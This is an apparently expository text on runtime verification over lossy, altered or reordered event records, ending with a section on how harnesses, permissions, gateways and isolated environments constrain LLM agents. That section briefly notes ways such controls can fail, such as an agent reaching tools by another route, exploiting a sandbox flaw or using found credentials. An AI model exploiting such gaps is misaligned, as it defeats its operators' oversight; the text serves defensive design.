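The theorem gives short proofs of several results. For example, repeated loss can reduce any sequence to the empty one, so a requirement is immune to loss only if every sequence gets the same verdict as the empty one. The monitor's verdict for such a requirement therefore never changes, whatever the record contains.

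Some verdicts can still be trustworthy when events are lost. Kauffman and colleagues call a requirement *tolerant* if inserting events can never make a correct run incorrect. A "satisfied" verdict is trustworthy for tolerant requirements, such as that an *approve* eventually happens. They call a requirement *permissive* if inserting events can never make an incorrect run correct. A "violated" verdict is trustworthy for permissive requirements, such as that no *delete* ever happens.

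Kauffman and colleagues also state the converse, that these are the only requirements with such trustworthy verdicts. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) show in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that this is false. "No *delete* ever happens" is not tolerant, but "satisfied" is trustworthy for it because the monitor never gives that verdict. A less trivial counterexample is the requirement that either an *approve* eventually happens or every event is *ask*. Inserting an *other* can make the run *ask*, *ask*, *ask*, … incorrect, so this requirement is not tolerant. But the monitor reports satisfaction only when it receives an *approve*, and that verdict is trustworthy.

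Alteration is the most damaging mutation, because repeated alterations can turn any sequence into any other of the same length. If a requirement is true of some runs and false of others, a sequence that gets the verdict "satisfied" could be an altered version of one that does not, and the same holds for "violated". So neither final verdict is trustworthy under alteration, except for requirements that are always true or always false.

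Repetition is the least damaging of these faults. Leslie Lamport argued in 1983 that temporal logic without the operator X ("next") cannot detect repeated events. Repetition therefore does not affect any requirement that LTL can express without X, including the permission rule. It can affect the requirement that the second event is an *approve*, which needs X, because *ask*, *approve* may arrive as *ask*, *ask*, *approve*.

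The next table lists the final verdicts that are trustworthy under each mutation, or "immune" if no verdict can change.

| Requirement | Loss | Alteration | Repetition | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an *approve* eventually happens | satisfied | none | immune | immune |
| no *delete* ever happens | violated | none | immune | immune |
| *approve* happens at least twice | satisfied | none | none | immune |
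| no *delete* before an *approve* | none | none | immune | none |
| the second event is an *approve* | none | none | none | none |
| every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve* | immune | immune | immune | immune |

The last row looks best, but only because that requirement never gets a final verdict.

### A mistaken claim about reordering

Kauffman and colleagues define two classes of requirement and prove that both are immune to reordering. Each requirement is based on a finite set S of events. For an *inclusion* requirement, a run is correct exactly if every event in S occurs in it. For an *exclusion* requirement, a run is incorrect exactly if every event in S occurs in it. They also claim that no other requirement has a trustworthy verdict under reordering, apart from those whose verdict is always "undecided".

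One of their own examples, "eventually p and always q", contradicts this claim. Suppose the requirement for the file-clearing program is that an *approve* eventually happens and no *delete* ever does. The monitor reports a violation if the record contains a *delete* and is otherwise undecided. The order of events doesn't affect the verdict, so the requirement is immune to reordering.

Yet the requirement belongs to neither class. It is not an inclusion requirement, because adding a *delete* to a correct run makes the run incorrect, although every event in S still occurs. If it were an exclusion requirement, S could contain no event except *ask*, because a run of only *ask* is incorrect. But then the run *ask*, *approve*, *approve*, … would also be incorrect, although the requirement counts it as correct.

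The proof of the claim assumes that at least one correct run and at least one incorrect run each contain every kind of event, but in this example no correct run contains a *delete*. The article's informal description of exclusion requirements is broader than its definition and would include this example.

A requirement is immune to reordering exactly when the monitor's verdict depends only on how many times each event occurs in the record. This follows from the single-mutation theorem, because repeatedly swapping neighboring events can produce any order. Even the broader description is therefore too narrow, since it leaves out requirements that depend on counts, such as the requirement that *approve* happens at least twice.

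### How common the robust requirements are

To find out how many practical requirements withstand these faults, Kauffman and colleagues used a survey by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. The survey sorts 555 requirements from at least 35 sources into a few patterns. Of the 555 requirements, 438 have "global scope", meaning that they apply to the whole run, not just a part of it such as the time between two events.

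| Pattern | Example | Global-scope requirements | Effect of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| absence, universality, existence | no *delete* ever happens | 163 (37.2%) | final verdicts trustworthy under loss; immune to repetition and reordering |
| precedence | no *delete* before an *approve* | 26 (5.9%) | immune to repetition |
| response | every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve* | 249 (56.8%) | not monitorable, so trivially immune |

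The last two rows include longer chains of events. Kauffman and colleagues give 56.8% to precedence and 5.9% to response, but the counts in the survey show that these shares should be swapped. If their figures were right, about 94% of the requirements would be monitorable and immune to at least repetition. In fact, the largest group is response, whose requirements an ordinary monitor cannot check even over a perfect connection. A typical one, from the survey's website, *Survey of Property Specifications*, is that when someone presses a landing button, the lift will eventually arrive at that landing with its doors open.

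Some groups in the table also mix monitorable and non-monitorable requirements. According to Dwyer and colleagues, the universality pattern includes 13 requirements that something happen infinitely often, which no monitor can check. But 49 of the response requirements are stricter variants whose violations a monitor can detect. Eight require the response at the next step, and 41 forbid some event before the response, such as a *delete* between an *ask* and its *approve*. With these adjustments, just under half of the global-scope requirements are not monitorable.

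An assumption can make a response requirement monitorable, but the requirement then loses its trivial immunity. Under the two-asks assumption, the record *ask*, *ask* proves that a request will go unanswered. But if the connection may lose events, the program may have sent *ask*, *approve*, *ask*. If it may repeat events, the program may have sent *ask* only once. In either case, a reported violation is not trustworthy.

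### Testing immunity on the monitor

Some requirements fit none of the patterns, and engineers may define mutations outside the classes above. For these cases, Kauffman and colleagues give an algorithm that tests whether a given requirement is immune to a given mutation. It adapts John Hopcroft and Richard Karp's method for testing whether two finite automata are equivalent.

Kauffman and colleagues apply the algorithm to each of the two deterministic automata that make up a three-valued monitor. It is easier to follow on the combined monitor:

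1. From every state the monitor can reach, follow the shortest sequences that the mutation can change, both as sent and as received. Put the two resulting states in the same group.
2. For any two states in step 1, follow each possible next event from both, and merge the groups of the states this leads to. Do the same for each new pair that caused a merger, until no groups are left to merge.
3. The requirement is immune if no group contains states with different verdicts.

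The second step works because the events after a fault arrive as the system sent them. If the two states in a pair could lead to different verdicts on the same later events, the fault could change the verdict.

For the permission rule under loss, the shortest sequences are single events. If the program sends *approve* in the undecided state, the monitor should move to "satisfied", but it stays in "undecided" if the *approve* is lost. The two states therefore go in the same group, and because their verdicts differ, the rule is not immune to loss. A second *approve* or *delete* in a row leaves the monitor in the same state as the first, so each state stays in its own group and the rule is immune to repetition.

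Now suppose the connection can lose only *ask* and *other*. These events never change the monitor's state, so the rule is immune to this narrower mutation and therefore monitorable over this connection, although it has no trustworthy verdict over one that can lose any event.

For the four basic mutations, the test's running time is nearly linear in the number of monitor states. It also depends on the number of kinds of event, and it grows exponentially with the length of the shortest sequences that the mutation can change. That length is two for reordering and one for the other three, but a mutation that affects only long sequences could make the test impractical. Building the monitor usually takes longer than running the test, but Kauffman and colleagues consider this acceptable because the test runs in advance and the monitor is needed anyway.

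The algorithm does not test whether a single verdict is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a one-way condition, from the record to the original, so merging states into groups would lose information. A search through ordered pairs of monitor states, similar to the two-copy test for diagnosability, could decide whether a verdict is trustworthy.

### A logic for noisy records

Ferguson and colleagues introduce a logic, EDMon, that expresses these notions as formulas. EDMon evaluates a formula at a point in a run, which consists of the prefix sent so far and the infinite remainder. It adds several operators to LTL, of which these matter most here:

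- D A means that the prefix determines A, so that A is true however the run continues.
- P A means that A is true for at least one continuation.
- ⟨obs\*⟩ A means that A becomes true after some number of further observations, possibly none.
- [μ] A means that A is true after every change that the mutation μ can make to the prefix.
- [μ⁻] A means that A is true for every prefix that μ could have turned into the present one.

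D A thus corresponds to the verdict "satisfied" and D ¬A to "violated". For any LTL requirement A, each notion below holds exactly when the formulas next to it are true at every point of every run.

| Notion | Formulas |
|---|---|
| A is monitorable | P ⟨obs\*⟩ (D A ∨ D ¬A) |
| "satisfied" is trustworthy under μ | D A → [μ⁻] D A |
| "violated" is trustworthy under μ | D ¬A → [μ⁻] D ¬A |
| A is immune to μ | the two formulas above, and D A → [μ] D A and D ¬A → [μ] D ¬A |

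The second row, for example, requires that if the record settles A as satisfied, so does every sequence that could have produced the record.

Ferguson and colleagues doubt that a complete set of axioms for EDMon exists, but the axioms they give are enough to prove the single-mutation theorem in a few lines, using a standard induction axiom from the logic of programs.

### Monitoring a stronger requirement

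The notion of a trustworthy verdict treats all records with the same verdict alike. Suppose the connection may alter at most one event, and the requirement is that a *delete* eventually happens. "Satisfied" is not trustworthy, because a single *delete* in the record may be an altered *other*. But if the record contains two *delete* events, at least one must be real.

An engineer can use this by monitoring a stronger requirement, B, in place of the requirement of interest, A. Ferguson and colleagues call B a *sufficient surrogate* for A if, whenever B is true of what the monitor received, A is true of what the system sent. The weakest surrogate is best because it misses the fewest cases in which A is true. In EDMon, the weakest surrogate for A is always [μ⁻] A. This formula only restates the problem, and existing monitors cannot process formulas of this kind, so the useful step is to find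 an equivalent formula in LTL.

Ferguson and colleagues do this for requirements that count events. Let F≥ᵏ B mean that B, a condition on a single step, holds at least k times. LTL can express this by nesting. For example, F≥² B is F(B ∧ X F B). If the connection may alter up to l events, the weakest surrogate for F≥ᵏ B is F≥ᵏ⁺ˡ B. Up to l of the occurrences in the record may be false, so k + l occurrences are enough to ensure that at least k are real, and fewer are not.

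Suppose the program may delete at most 10 files, and the connection may alter up to 2 events. If the record contains at least 13 *delete* events, the program has exceeded the limit. Another of their theorems shows that if the record contains fewer than 9, the program has not exceeded the limit so far. If it contains 9 to 12, the monitor cannot determine whether the program has exceeded the limit.

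The number of faults matters here, although it does not affect immunity. The single-mutation theorem concerns a monitor that checks the original requirement on the record, whereas this monitor checks a different requirement, chosen to suit the limit on faults. As a result, the alarm comes later, or not at all if the program deletes only 11 or 12 files. The method also needs a reliable limit on the number of alterations in the whole record, which is hard to justify for a connection that introduces errors at a steady rate. Ferguson and colleagues leave the general method for a later paper.

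### Combining two unreliable channels

Two channels sometimes carry the same events but have different faults. Ferguson and colleagues prove a theorem about such a pair, in which one channel may swap two neighboring events and the other may alter one event. If both channels report the same sequence, and its events are all different, then every event except the last is certain.

Suppose both channels report *ask*, *approve*, *delete*. If the first channel had swapped two of these three events, the true sequence would differ from the report in two places. The second channel can alter only one event, so it could not have given the same report. The first two events were therefore *ask* and *approve*.

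The last event is less certain, because the first channel may have swapped it with the event after it:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | *ask* | *approve* | *other* | *delete* |
| Channel that may swap | *ask* | *approve* | *delete* | *other* |
| Channel that may alter | *ask* | *approve* | *delete* | *delete* |

Even so, the two reports together prove that the permission rule is satisfied, since an *approve* came before any *delete*. Neither report could prove this alone, because each could have come from a sequence that breaks the rule. The first channel could have turned *ask*, *delete*, *approve* into *ask*, *approve*, *delete*, and the second could have turned *ask*, *delete*, *delete* into the same report.

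The theorem depends on the limits of one swap and one alteration. If the second channel may alter two events, both channels can turn *ask*, *delete*, *approve* into *ask*, *approve*, *delete*, so their agreement no longer proves that the program had permission.

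## Using known gaps, timestamps and channel models

A sender can make an unreliable record more useful by numbering its messages. If message 3 arrives but message 2 does not, the monitor can infer that exactly one event is missing and where it belongs, so the loss becomes a marked gap.

When events could disappear undetected, no verdict on the permission rule (no *delete* before an *approve*) was trustworthy. With numbered messages, a verdict is trustworthy if the record has no gap before its first *approve* or *delete*. Later gaps don't matter because the verdict is already final.

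An earlier gap can leave the verdict unknown forever unless the missing message arrives. Suppose the record is *ask*, one missing event, *delete*. The program had permission if the missing event was an *approve* and broke the rule otherwise. Both verdicts are permanent and any events could follow either, so later events can't show which is correct.

### Monitoring across a gap

Other requirements allow a monitor to recover after a gap. Suppose each *approve* permits only one *delete*. The monitor has three states: "locked", "unlocked" (an approval is waiting) and "violated". In *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020) handle gaps by tracking every state the monitor could be in, much like a belief state.

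| Received | Possible states |
|---|---|
| *ask* | locked |
| *approve* | unlocked |
| gap of two events | locked, unlocked, violated |
| *delete* | locked, violated |
| *delete* | violated |

The first *delete* after the gap may have used an unused approval from earlier, but the second cannot have, so the program broke the rule whatever happened in the gap. The length of the gap also matters. If only one event were missing after the *approve*, that event could not be a violation, because the *approve* would have permitted a single *delete*.

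A *loss model* specifies which sequences of original events each received symbol may stand for. The symbol for a gap of two may stand for any sequence of two events, while an ordinary *delete* stands only for itself. If S is the current set of states and the symbol g arrives, the new set contains every state that the original monitor can reach from a state in S by reading a sequence that g may stand for. The monitor therefore never needs to store the record.

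Kushwaha and colleagues call a monitor *complete* if it reports a violation only when every original sequence that fits the record is a violation. Many other writers call this soundness. A monitor that never reports anything is complete, so they also define an *optimal* monitor as a complete one that reports a violation on every record where any complete monitor does. They prove that the set-based monitor is optimal if it reports a violation once "violated" is the only state left. Each state in the set comes from some original sequence that fits the record, so while another state remains, the program may have followed the rule and a report could be a false alarm.

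An engineer who prefers false alarms to missed violations can report a violation as soon as "violated" enters the set, which in the table happens at the gap.

A sender can also report more about a gap than its length. If it reports that it skipped two *ask* events, the permission rule is unaffected. If it reports one *approve* and one *delete* but not their order, either verdict is possible. Such summaries are useful when a program deliberately drops events to save time. For instance, it can stop reporting inside a loop and send one symbol at the end that stands for every sequence the loop could have produced.

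If the original monitor has n states, the set-based monitor can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. To save space, an engineer can replace some of the sets with larger ones. The resulting monitor raises no false alarms but may miss violations that the optimal monitor would report.

Kushwaha and colleagues simulated gaps for 26 requirements, mostly about the correct use of Java library classes. On traces of 5 to 10 events, monitoring switched off at each event with a probability of 10% or 30%, for an average of three or six events. In the setting with the fewest losses, the monitor processed an average of 84.9% of the events and detected 60% to 95% of violations, depending on the requirement. In the setting with the most losses, it processed an average of 54.2% and detected 15% to 71%. It raised no false alarms, as the theory guarantees. But the simulation chose events at random with equal probability,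 so the detection rates may differ for real programs.

Kushwaha and colleagues leave open why the requirements differ so much. One possible reason can be seen in the two rules for the file-clearing program. Under the one-use rule, two *delete* events in a row lead to "violated" from every state. Under the permission rule, no sequence of events leads from "satisfied" to "violated", so a monitor that may already be in "satisfied" can never prove a violation. The researchers left out some requirements for which gaps make monitoring trivial, such as the requirement that an event happen at most once.

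### Messages that arrive late

A monitor can also use sequence numbers to detect messages that arrive out of order. If it holds messages back to sort them, it might wait forever for one that the network has lost. The monitor in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) instead processes each message as it arrives. Every message contains the sender's name, a sequence number and the time of the event.

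The monitor keeps a timeline of known events and the gaps between them. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives a banking example in which the timeline starts as a single gap covering all of time. When the monitor receives information that Alice made a transaction at time 3, it splits the gap in two. If it also receives information that nothing happened before time 3, it removes the earlier gap.

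Suppose the owner of the file-clearing program must approve every *ask* within five seconds. The program sends six messages, but message 2 never arrives and message 5 arrives late.

| Message | Event | *Ask* at time 1 | *Ask* at time 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ask* at time 1 | unknown | |
| 3 | *approve* at time 4 | satisfied | |
| 4 | *ask* at time 7 | satisfied | unknown |
| 6 | *other* at time 13 | satisfied | unknown |
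| 5 | *delete* at time 8 | satisfied | violated |

The *approve* settles the first request at once, although message 2 is still missing. A monitor that sorted its messages first would still be waiting for message 2. The second request stays unknown after message 6, because message 5 could be an *approve* from before time 12.

Basin and colleagues include "unknown" as a truth value in their logic. For example, "true or unknown" is true because the unknown part cannot change the answer, while "false or unknown" is unknown. They prove that further messages can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false" but can never change a "true" or "false" verdict. A user can therefore act on such a verdict without waiting for late messages.

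If the program stops producing events after the second *ask*, no higher sequence number arrives to show that nothing is missing. Programs can therefore send "alive" messages with the time and current sequence number when there has been no event for a while. Such a message at time 13 would show that the deadline had passed without an *approve*.

The method sometimes fails to report a verdict that already follows from the requirement. No run can satisfy "p always holds, and there is always a later point at which p is false", but the monitor doesn't report a violation until its input shows that p is false. To report every verdict as early as possible, it would have to recognize all contradictory requirements, and no algorithm can do this for the real-time logic that Basin and colleagues use.

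The verdicts also depend on accurate clocks. If two clocks can differ by up to a millisecond, a check that replies arrive within 100 milliseconds may raise false alarms. Basin and colleagues suggest extending the permitted period by a millisecond on each side, which avoids the false alarms but lets some slightly late replies pass.

They tested a prototype on artificial bank logs that each covered 60 seconds. At 100 events per second, the simplest policy took less than a second to check when messages arrived in order and about two seconds when they were most disordered. For two more complex policies, checking time rose steeply with disorder, and memory use reached almost a gigabyte in some tests. The prototype could keep up with hundreds of events per second when policies tracked individual customers and amounts, and with several thousand when they did not. MonPoly, an older tool that requires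 messages in order, was up to a thousand times faster on comparable policies.

### Sending each event twice

Knowledge of the channel is more useful when combined with knowledge of the system. Suppose the program sends every *approve* and every *delete* twice in a row, and the connection may lose events without marking the gap. An ordinary monitor checks the permission rule.

| Sent | Received | Correct verdict | Monitor's verdict |
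|---|---|---|---|
| *approve*, *approve*, *delete*, *delete* | *approve*, *delete*, *delete* | satisfied | satisfied |
| *delete*, *delete*, *approve*, *approve* | *delete*, *approve*, *approve* | violated | violated |
| *approve*, *approve*, *delete*, *delete* | *delete*, *delete* | satisfied | violated |
| *delete*, *delete*, *approve*, *approve* | *approve*, *approve* | violated | satisfied |

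One loss cannot make the monitor give a wrong final verdict, because it cannot remove both copies of an event. At worst, it delays the verdict by one event, until the second copy arrives. Two losses can remove both copies and reverse the verdict.

Under the single-mutation theorem, a requirement that withstands one loss withstands any number of losses. The theorem does not apply here because it requires every run to be possible. If *approve*, *approve*, *delete*, *delete* loses both approvals, the result is *delete*, *delete*, but the sequence after the first loss is *approve*, *delete*, *delete*, which this program could never have sent.

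A monitor that uses the sending rule can sometimes reach a verdict despite two losses. Suppose the connection loses at most two events in the whole run and the record is *delete*, *delete*, *approve*, *ask*. Because *approve* appears only once, its other copy must be missing, so at most one other event was lost. The connection therefore cannot have lost a pair of *approve* events from the start, so the program broke the rule being monitored.

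Sequence numbers help even more, because a marked gap of one event cannot hide a pair. The connection can therefore lose any number of events without misleading the monitor, as long as it never loses two in a row.

### Sensors that miss some events

Robust diagnosability means that a hidden fault is still sure to lead to an alarm when sensors are unreliable. Lilian Carvalho and colleagues studied this property in 2012. Wherever a sensor may miss an event, their method adds a hidden transition to the model with the same effect as the visible one, so the event can happen with or without being recorded.

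In the earlier diagnosability example, a working program repeats *ask*, *approve*, *delete*, while one whose permission has jammed only deletes. Two *delete* events in a row prove the jam if the sensors work. If they may miss some events, the guarantee depends on which:

| Events the sensors may miss | Is every jam still detected? |
|---|---|
| *ask* | yes, since a working program shows an *approve* between deletions |
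| *approve* | yes, since a working program shows an *ask* between deletions |
| *ask* and *approve* | no, since a working program may also show only deletions |
| *delete* | no, since a jammed program may show nothing more |

If there is no limit on losses, an unreliable event, meaning one that sensors may miss, contributes no more to this guarantee than an event they never detect. Suppose a faulty run and a fault-free run can leave the same record. Deleting the unreliable events from both records leaves them identical, so the runs would also look alike if the monitor never observed those events. Conversely, if the runs look alike without those events, they can leave the same record, because the sensors may miss all of them. An engineer can therefore treat unreliable events as hidden and run the ordinary two-copy test. In a particular run, the unreliable events that do arrive may still let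 the monitor raise the alarm sooner.

A limit on lost events can restore the guarantee. If the sensors never miss two events in a row, they always report an *ask* or an *approve* between two deletions by a working program, so two reported *delete* events in a row prove a jam.

### Imprecise and missing values

A sensor may also report an inaccurate number. The simplest approach is to replace each uncertain value with a range and calculate with the ranges, but this discards useful information. In an example from Kallwies and colleagues, a monitor keeps a running total of the last three readings of a processor's load. The total must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

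After three readings, the total is between 10 and 14. To update it, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the missing reading. If it tracks only ranges, the new total could be anywhere from 12 to 20, which is too wide to show whether the requirement is violated. If it instead calls the missing reading x, the old total is x + 9 and the new one is x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, so the requirement is violated whatever x was.

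This symbolic method tracks which uncertain values are the same, and assumptions can add further relations between them. When a requirement combines Boolean values with linear algebra, the monitor may need more and more memory to keep every conclusion. Kallwies and colleagues then replace some formulas with ranges. The monitor's conclusions remain correct, although it may miss some.

One of their two studies used records of real test drives to check whether each drive was a valid emissions test. When 20% of the readings could be off by up to 7%, both the symbolic monitor and the method with ranges reached the correct answer. The methods differed when readings were missing completely. Neither could reach a verdict without assumptions, but the symbolic monitor gave the correct answer with up to 4% of the readings missing under the assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change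 little from one reading to the next.

The study of heart monitoring shows a clearer advantage. The task was to find 14 heartbeats in 2,700 readings from an electrocardiogram.

| Problem with the readings | Symbolic method | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| errors of up to 20% in some readings | correct result with 20% of readings affected | many wrongly detected beats with only 5% affected |
| bursts of 5 to 20 missing readings | uncertain near each burst, then recovered | did not recover after the first burst |

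With the added assumption that heartbeats are more than 160 readings (roughly half a second) apart, the monitor could identify a beat directly after a burst. The assumption would fail for a heart that beats faster than about 120 times a minute, as many do during exercise. The prototype was also too slow for live use, since it took 97 milliseconds to process each reading and a new one arrived about every 3 milliseconds.

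### Estimating what a gap contained

If neither verdict is certain, a monitor can still estimate how likely each one is. Scott Stoller and colleagues proposed this in 2011 for monitors that save resources by observing a program only part of the time. According to Basin and colleagues, the method uses a hidden Markov model, trained in advance, to estimate the missing events and calculate the probability that the requirement holds. Such a model assigns probabilities to moves between unseen states and to the events each state produces.

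A simpler model is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the monitor of the permission rule receives *ask*, a gap of one event and *delete*, and that past runs give these probabilities:

| Missing event | Probability after *ask* | Probability of *delete* next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *approve* | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.4500 |
| *other* | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| *delete* | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |

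The last two rows are violations. Their share of the total is 0.0028 / 0.4528, so the probability of a violation is about 0.6%.

But the low figure depends on the program behaving as it did before. If an update makes the program delete files after half of all refusals, the 0.01 in the second row becomes 0.50, and the probability of a violation rises to about 8.5%. A monitor that still used the old figures would underestimate this risk. A probability can help someone decide which gaps to investigate, but it can't establish whether a violation occurred.

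### Bursts of losses and false matches

People who estimate how many violations a monitor will miss often assume that each event is lost independently of the others. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa et al., 2026) tests this assumption on rules that software extracted from recorded network traffic. These rules check for at least one matching event within a period of time, so any one of several events may be enough.

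Suppose a rule reports every *delete* that comes within a minute after an *ask*. To report a given *delete*, the monitor has to receive it and at least one *ask* from the preceding minute. If each event disappears with probability p and there were m such *ask* events, the probability of detection is

(1 − p)(1 − pᵐ).

With half of all events lost, this is 25% for a single *ask*, about 44% for three and nearly 50% for many. Kekatos and colleagues prove a general version for rules with several such periods, if the events that can fill them do not overlap and can be combined freely. Their traffic data usually contained dozens or hundreds of suitable events, so detection depended almost entirely on whether the event that triggers the rule arrived.

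Real losses were far more harmful than random ones because they came in bursts. Kekatos and colleagues sent 2,000 messages to a message broker (software that stores and forwards messages) with room for 500. It kept only the last 500 and, in one configuration, reported no error to the sender. They then removed the same block from the traffic records, but kept all the events that trigger the rules. The monitor found only 23% to 51% of the original matches. When they removed the same proportion at random, it found 98% to 99%.

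Sending each event twice in a row would help little against such a burst, since both copies would probably be lost together. In another configuration, the broker rejected the excess messages and reported each rejection, so the sender could mark the gap.

Disorder can cause the opposite error, because it can move unrelated events close enough together to match. Kekatos and colleagues evaluated rules using the times when events reached the monitoring system. For one rule with a four-second limit, random shifts of up to 16 seconds raised the share of events with a match from 18% to 51%. In a thinned-out set of labeled industrial network traffic, shifts raised one rule's false alarms by about a third, or 8,522, while the number of attacks detected barely changed. Another rule improved slightly, so it is hard to predict whether shifts will help or hurt a given rule.

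The number of false matches may peak when the shifts are about as long as the rule's time limit, because larger shifts can spread events too far apart to match. In the broker test, which used one sender and one connection, every message that arrived was in order. Delays varied by at most 28 milliseconds, too little to matter for a limit of four seconds.

Basin and colleagues use timestamps from the source, which prevent late arrival from creating false matches, but only if the clocks agree. The traffic data came from 21 receivers whose clocks all started at zero. When Kekatos and colleagues merged the records unchanged, one rule appeared to match 91.6% of the relevant events, because packets on different continents seemed to arrive within seconds of each other. After they shifted the records so that no two receivers overlapped in time, the figure fell to 11.6%.

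## Assumptions enforced by the software around an AI agent

So far, the models of the file-clearing program have come from its code or its designers. Now suppose that a large language model decides what the program does next, making the program an AI agent. Its behavior then depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from them which events can follow which. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, treat the language model as an arbitrary function from text to text, an assumption that rules out no behavior.

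But text can't delete files by itself. A surrounding program, the harness, checks the model's reply for a tool request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The harness and the tools are ordinary software, which engineers can read, test and sometimes verify. Any limit this software enforces holds whatever the model writes, even in situations nobody has tried, which a predictor fitted to the agent's past behavior can't guarantee.

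### Where the limits come from

The simplest limit is a fixed list of tools. If the agent's only tools are *ask* and *delete*, every action it takes is one of these two. The system that Kamath and colleagues built accepts a tool call only if it names a listed tool and each input has the right type. The guarantee depends on this check and on each tool doing only what its definition describes. It is weak if one of the tools runs arbitrary code, since a script can delete files while the record shows only that the agent ran a script. Checking types doesn't help much either, because almost any string can be a file name. In the agents examined in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a tool's definition is a description in ordinary language that becomes part of the model's input and can contain instructions.

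Permissions rule out some events. If the agent's account has no rights outside one folder, no run contains a deletion elsewhere. The operating system or an online service enforces this, provided that the agent has its own account with only the rights it needs. The agents in *Ring-0 by Default* had no such account and acted with the user's full authority. Permissions can also be too broad. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent needs to email one outside lawyer but has permission to email any address. An agent that finds someone else's password or key also gains that person's rights.

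A gateway is a program that every tool call has to pass through. It can record earlier calls, so it can restrict the order of calls as well as their kind. If every violation of a safety requirement involves a tool call, the gateway can enforce the requirement by refusing any call that would complete a bad prefix. It can't make the agent or the owner eventually act. The guarantee fails if the agent has another route to the tools or if the gateway's record of earlier calls is wrong.

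An isolated environment has no connection to the outside, so every event in a run happens inside it and a harmful command can damage only what is there. The isolation depends on the network settings and on the software that separates the environment from everything else. A wrong setting can leave a connection open, and the agent may find a flaw in the software.

Other assumptions concern services that the operator doesn't control. A storage service's documentation may state, for example, that deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days. Nothing around the agent enforces this, and the provider may change the service or describe it wrongly. Other users can also interfere. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data behind the tools. One of their rules requires a refund to go to a gift card or to the payment method recorded for the order. If another process changed that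 record between the check and the refund, the check would no longer show that the refund followed the rule.

### A gateway that leaves nothing to monitor

Suppose the gateway refuses every *delete* until the owner's approval service has issued a token that the agent cannot forge. The allowed runs are exactly those in which no *delete* comes before an *approve*, so the assumption is the same as the permission rule. A monitor that relies on this assumption reports before the first event that the rule is satisfied. If the gateway works, this verdict is correct, but it contains no information about the agent, because every agent would get the same verdict.

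The gateway itself still has to be checked. If it lets through a *delete* without an *approve*, a monitor that assumes a working gateway gives the out-of-model verdict, and an ordinary monitor of the permission rule reports a violation. Either result is useful, but the monitor must get its record of deletions from the file system, because the gateway's own log would miss a deletion that went around the gateway. The gateway still makes the engineer's task easier, because it can be a short program with a few states, which model checking can handle.

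A weaker guarantee can leave more for the monitor to check. Suppose the gateway lets every call through but closes each session after 200 events, so that neither the agent nor the owner can act in it again. The owner may still leave requests unanswered, but the monitor can tell at event 200 whether this has happened, because any *ask* unanswered by then will stay unanswered.

| What the gateway guarantees | No *delete* before an *approve* | Every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve* |
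|---|---|---|
| nothing | settled by the first *approve* or *delete*, if there is one | never settled |
| no *delete* without approval | satisfied before the first event | never settled |
| the session closes after 200 events | settled by event 200 | settled by event 200 |

Under the 200-event limit, each requirement is both a safety and a co-safety requirement, so every run gets a verdict. However, "eventually" now means "before the session closes", so an owner who would have approved a minute after that counts as never having answered.

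### Checking rules before each tool call

Several recent systems act as gateways of this kind. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the user has to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. A condition can examine the whole run so far, so a rule could require an earlier *approve*, but an engineer has to program that search separately.

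In one test, an agent was instructed to write and run risky code. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. The rate was 91% after excluding two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. In a test with household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the agent's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds. Rules written by a language model caught 87% of the risky code, though some protected only the files named in the examples the model had seen.

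Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, has a rule language that can express the sequence of calls. For example, one rule allows an agent to look up an order only after it has identified a user, and only if that user owns the order. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the record free of bad prefixes.

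They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Model | Conformance to the rules, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

With freely downloadable models, average conformance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's perfect conformance follows from its design, if the formal rules match the written policy. The agents also completed more tasks, which is a more informative result.

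Agent-C can also express that one call must follow another, but it can't force the later call to happen. If that call is missing when the agent stops, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does more to get such requirements met. It turns LTL rules into a game between the agent, which chooses tool calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. It blocks any call that breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. If the agent tries to finish while a requirement is unmet, MENTOR refuses and suggests a call that would help. The agent may still keep making permitted calls that don't help, so MENTOR guarantees only that no session ends normally with a requirement unmet.

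MENTOR's guarantee also depends on language models, which translate a company's written manual into formal rules before the run and label the text that tools return during it. Anand and colleagues test the translation on example runs but acknowledge that these tests don't prove it captures every requirement.

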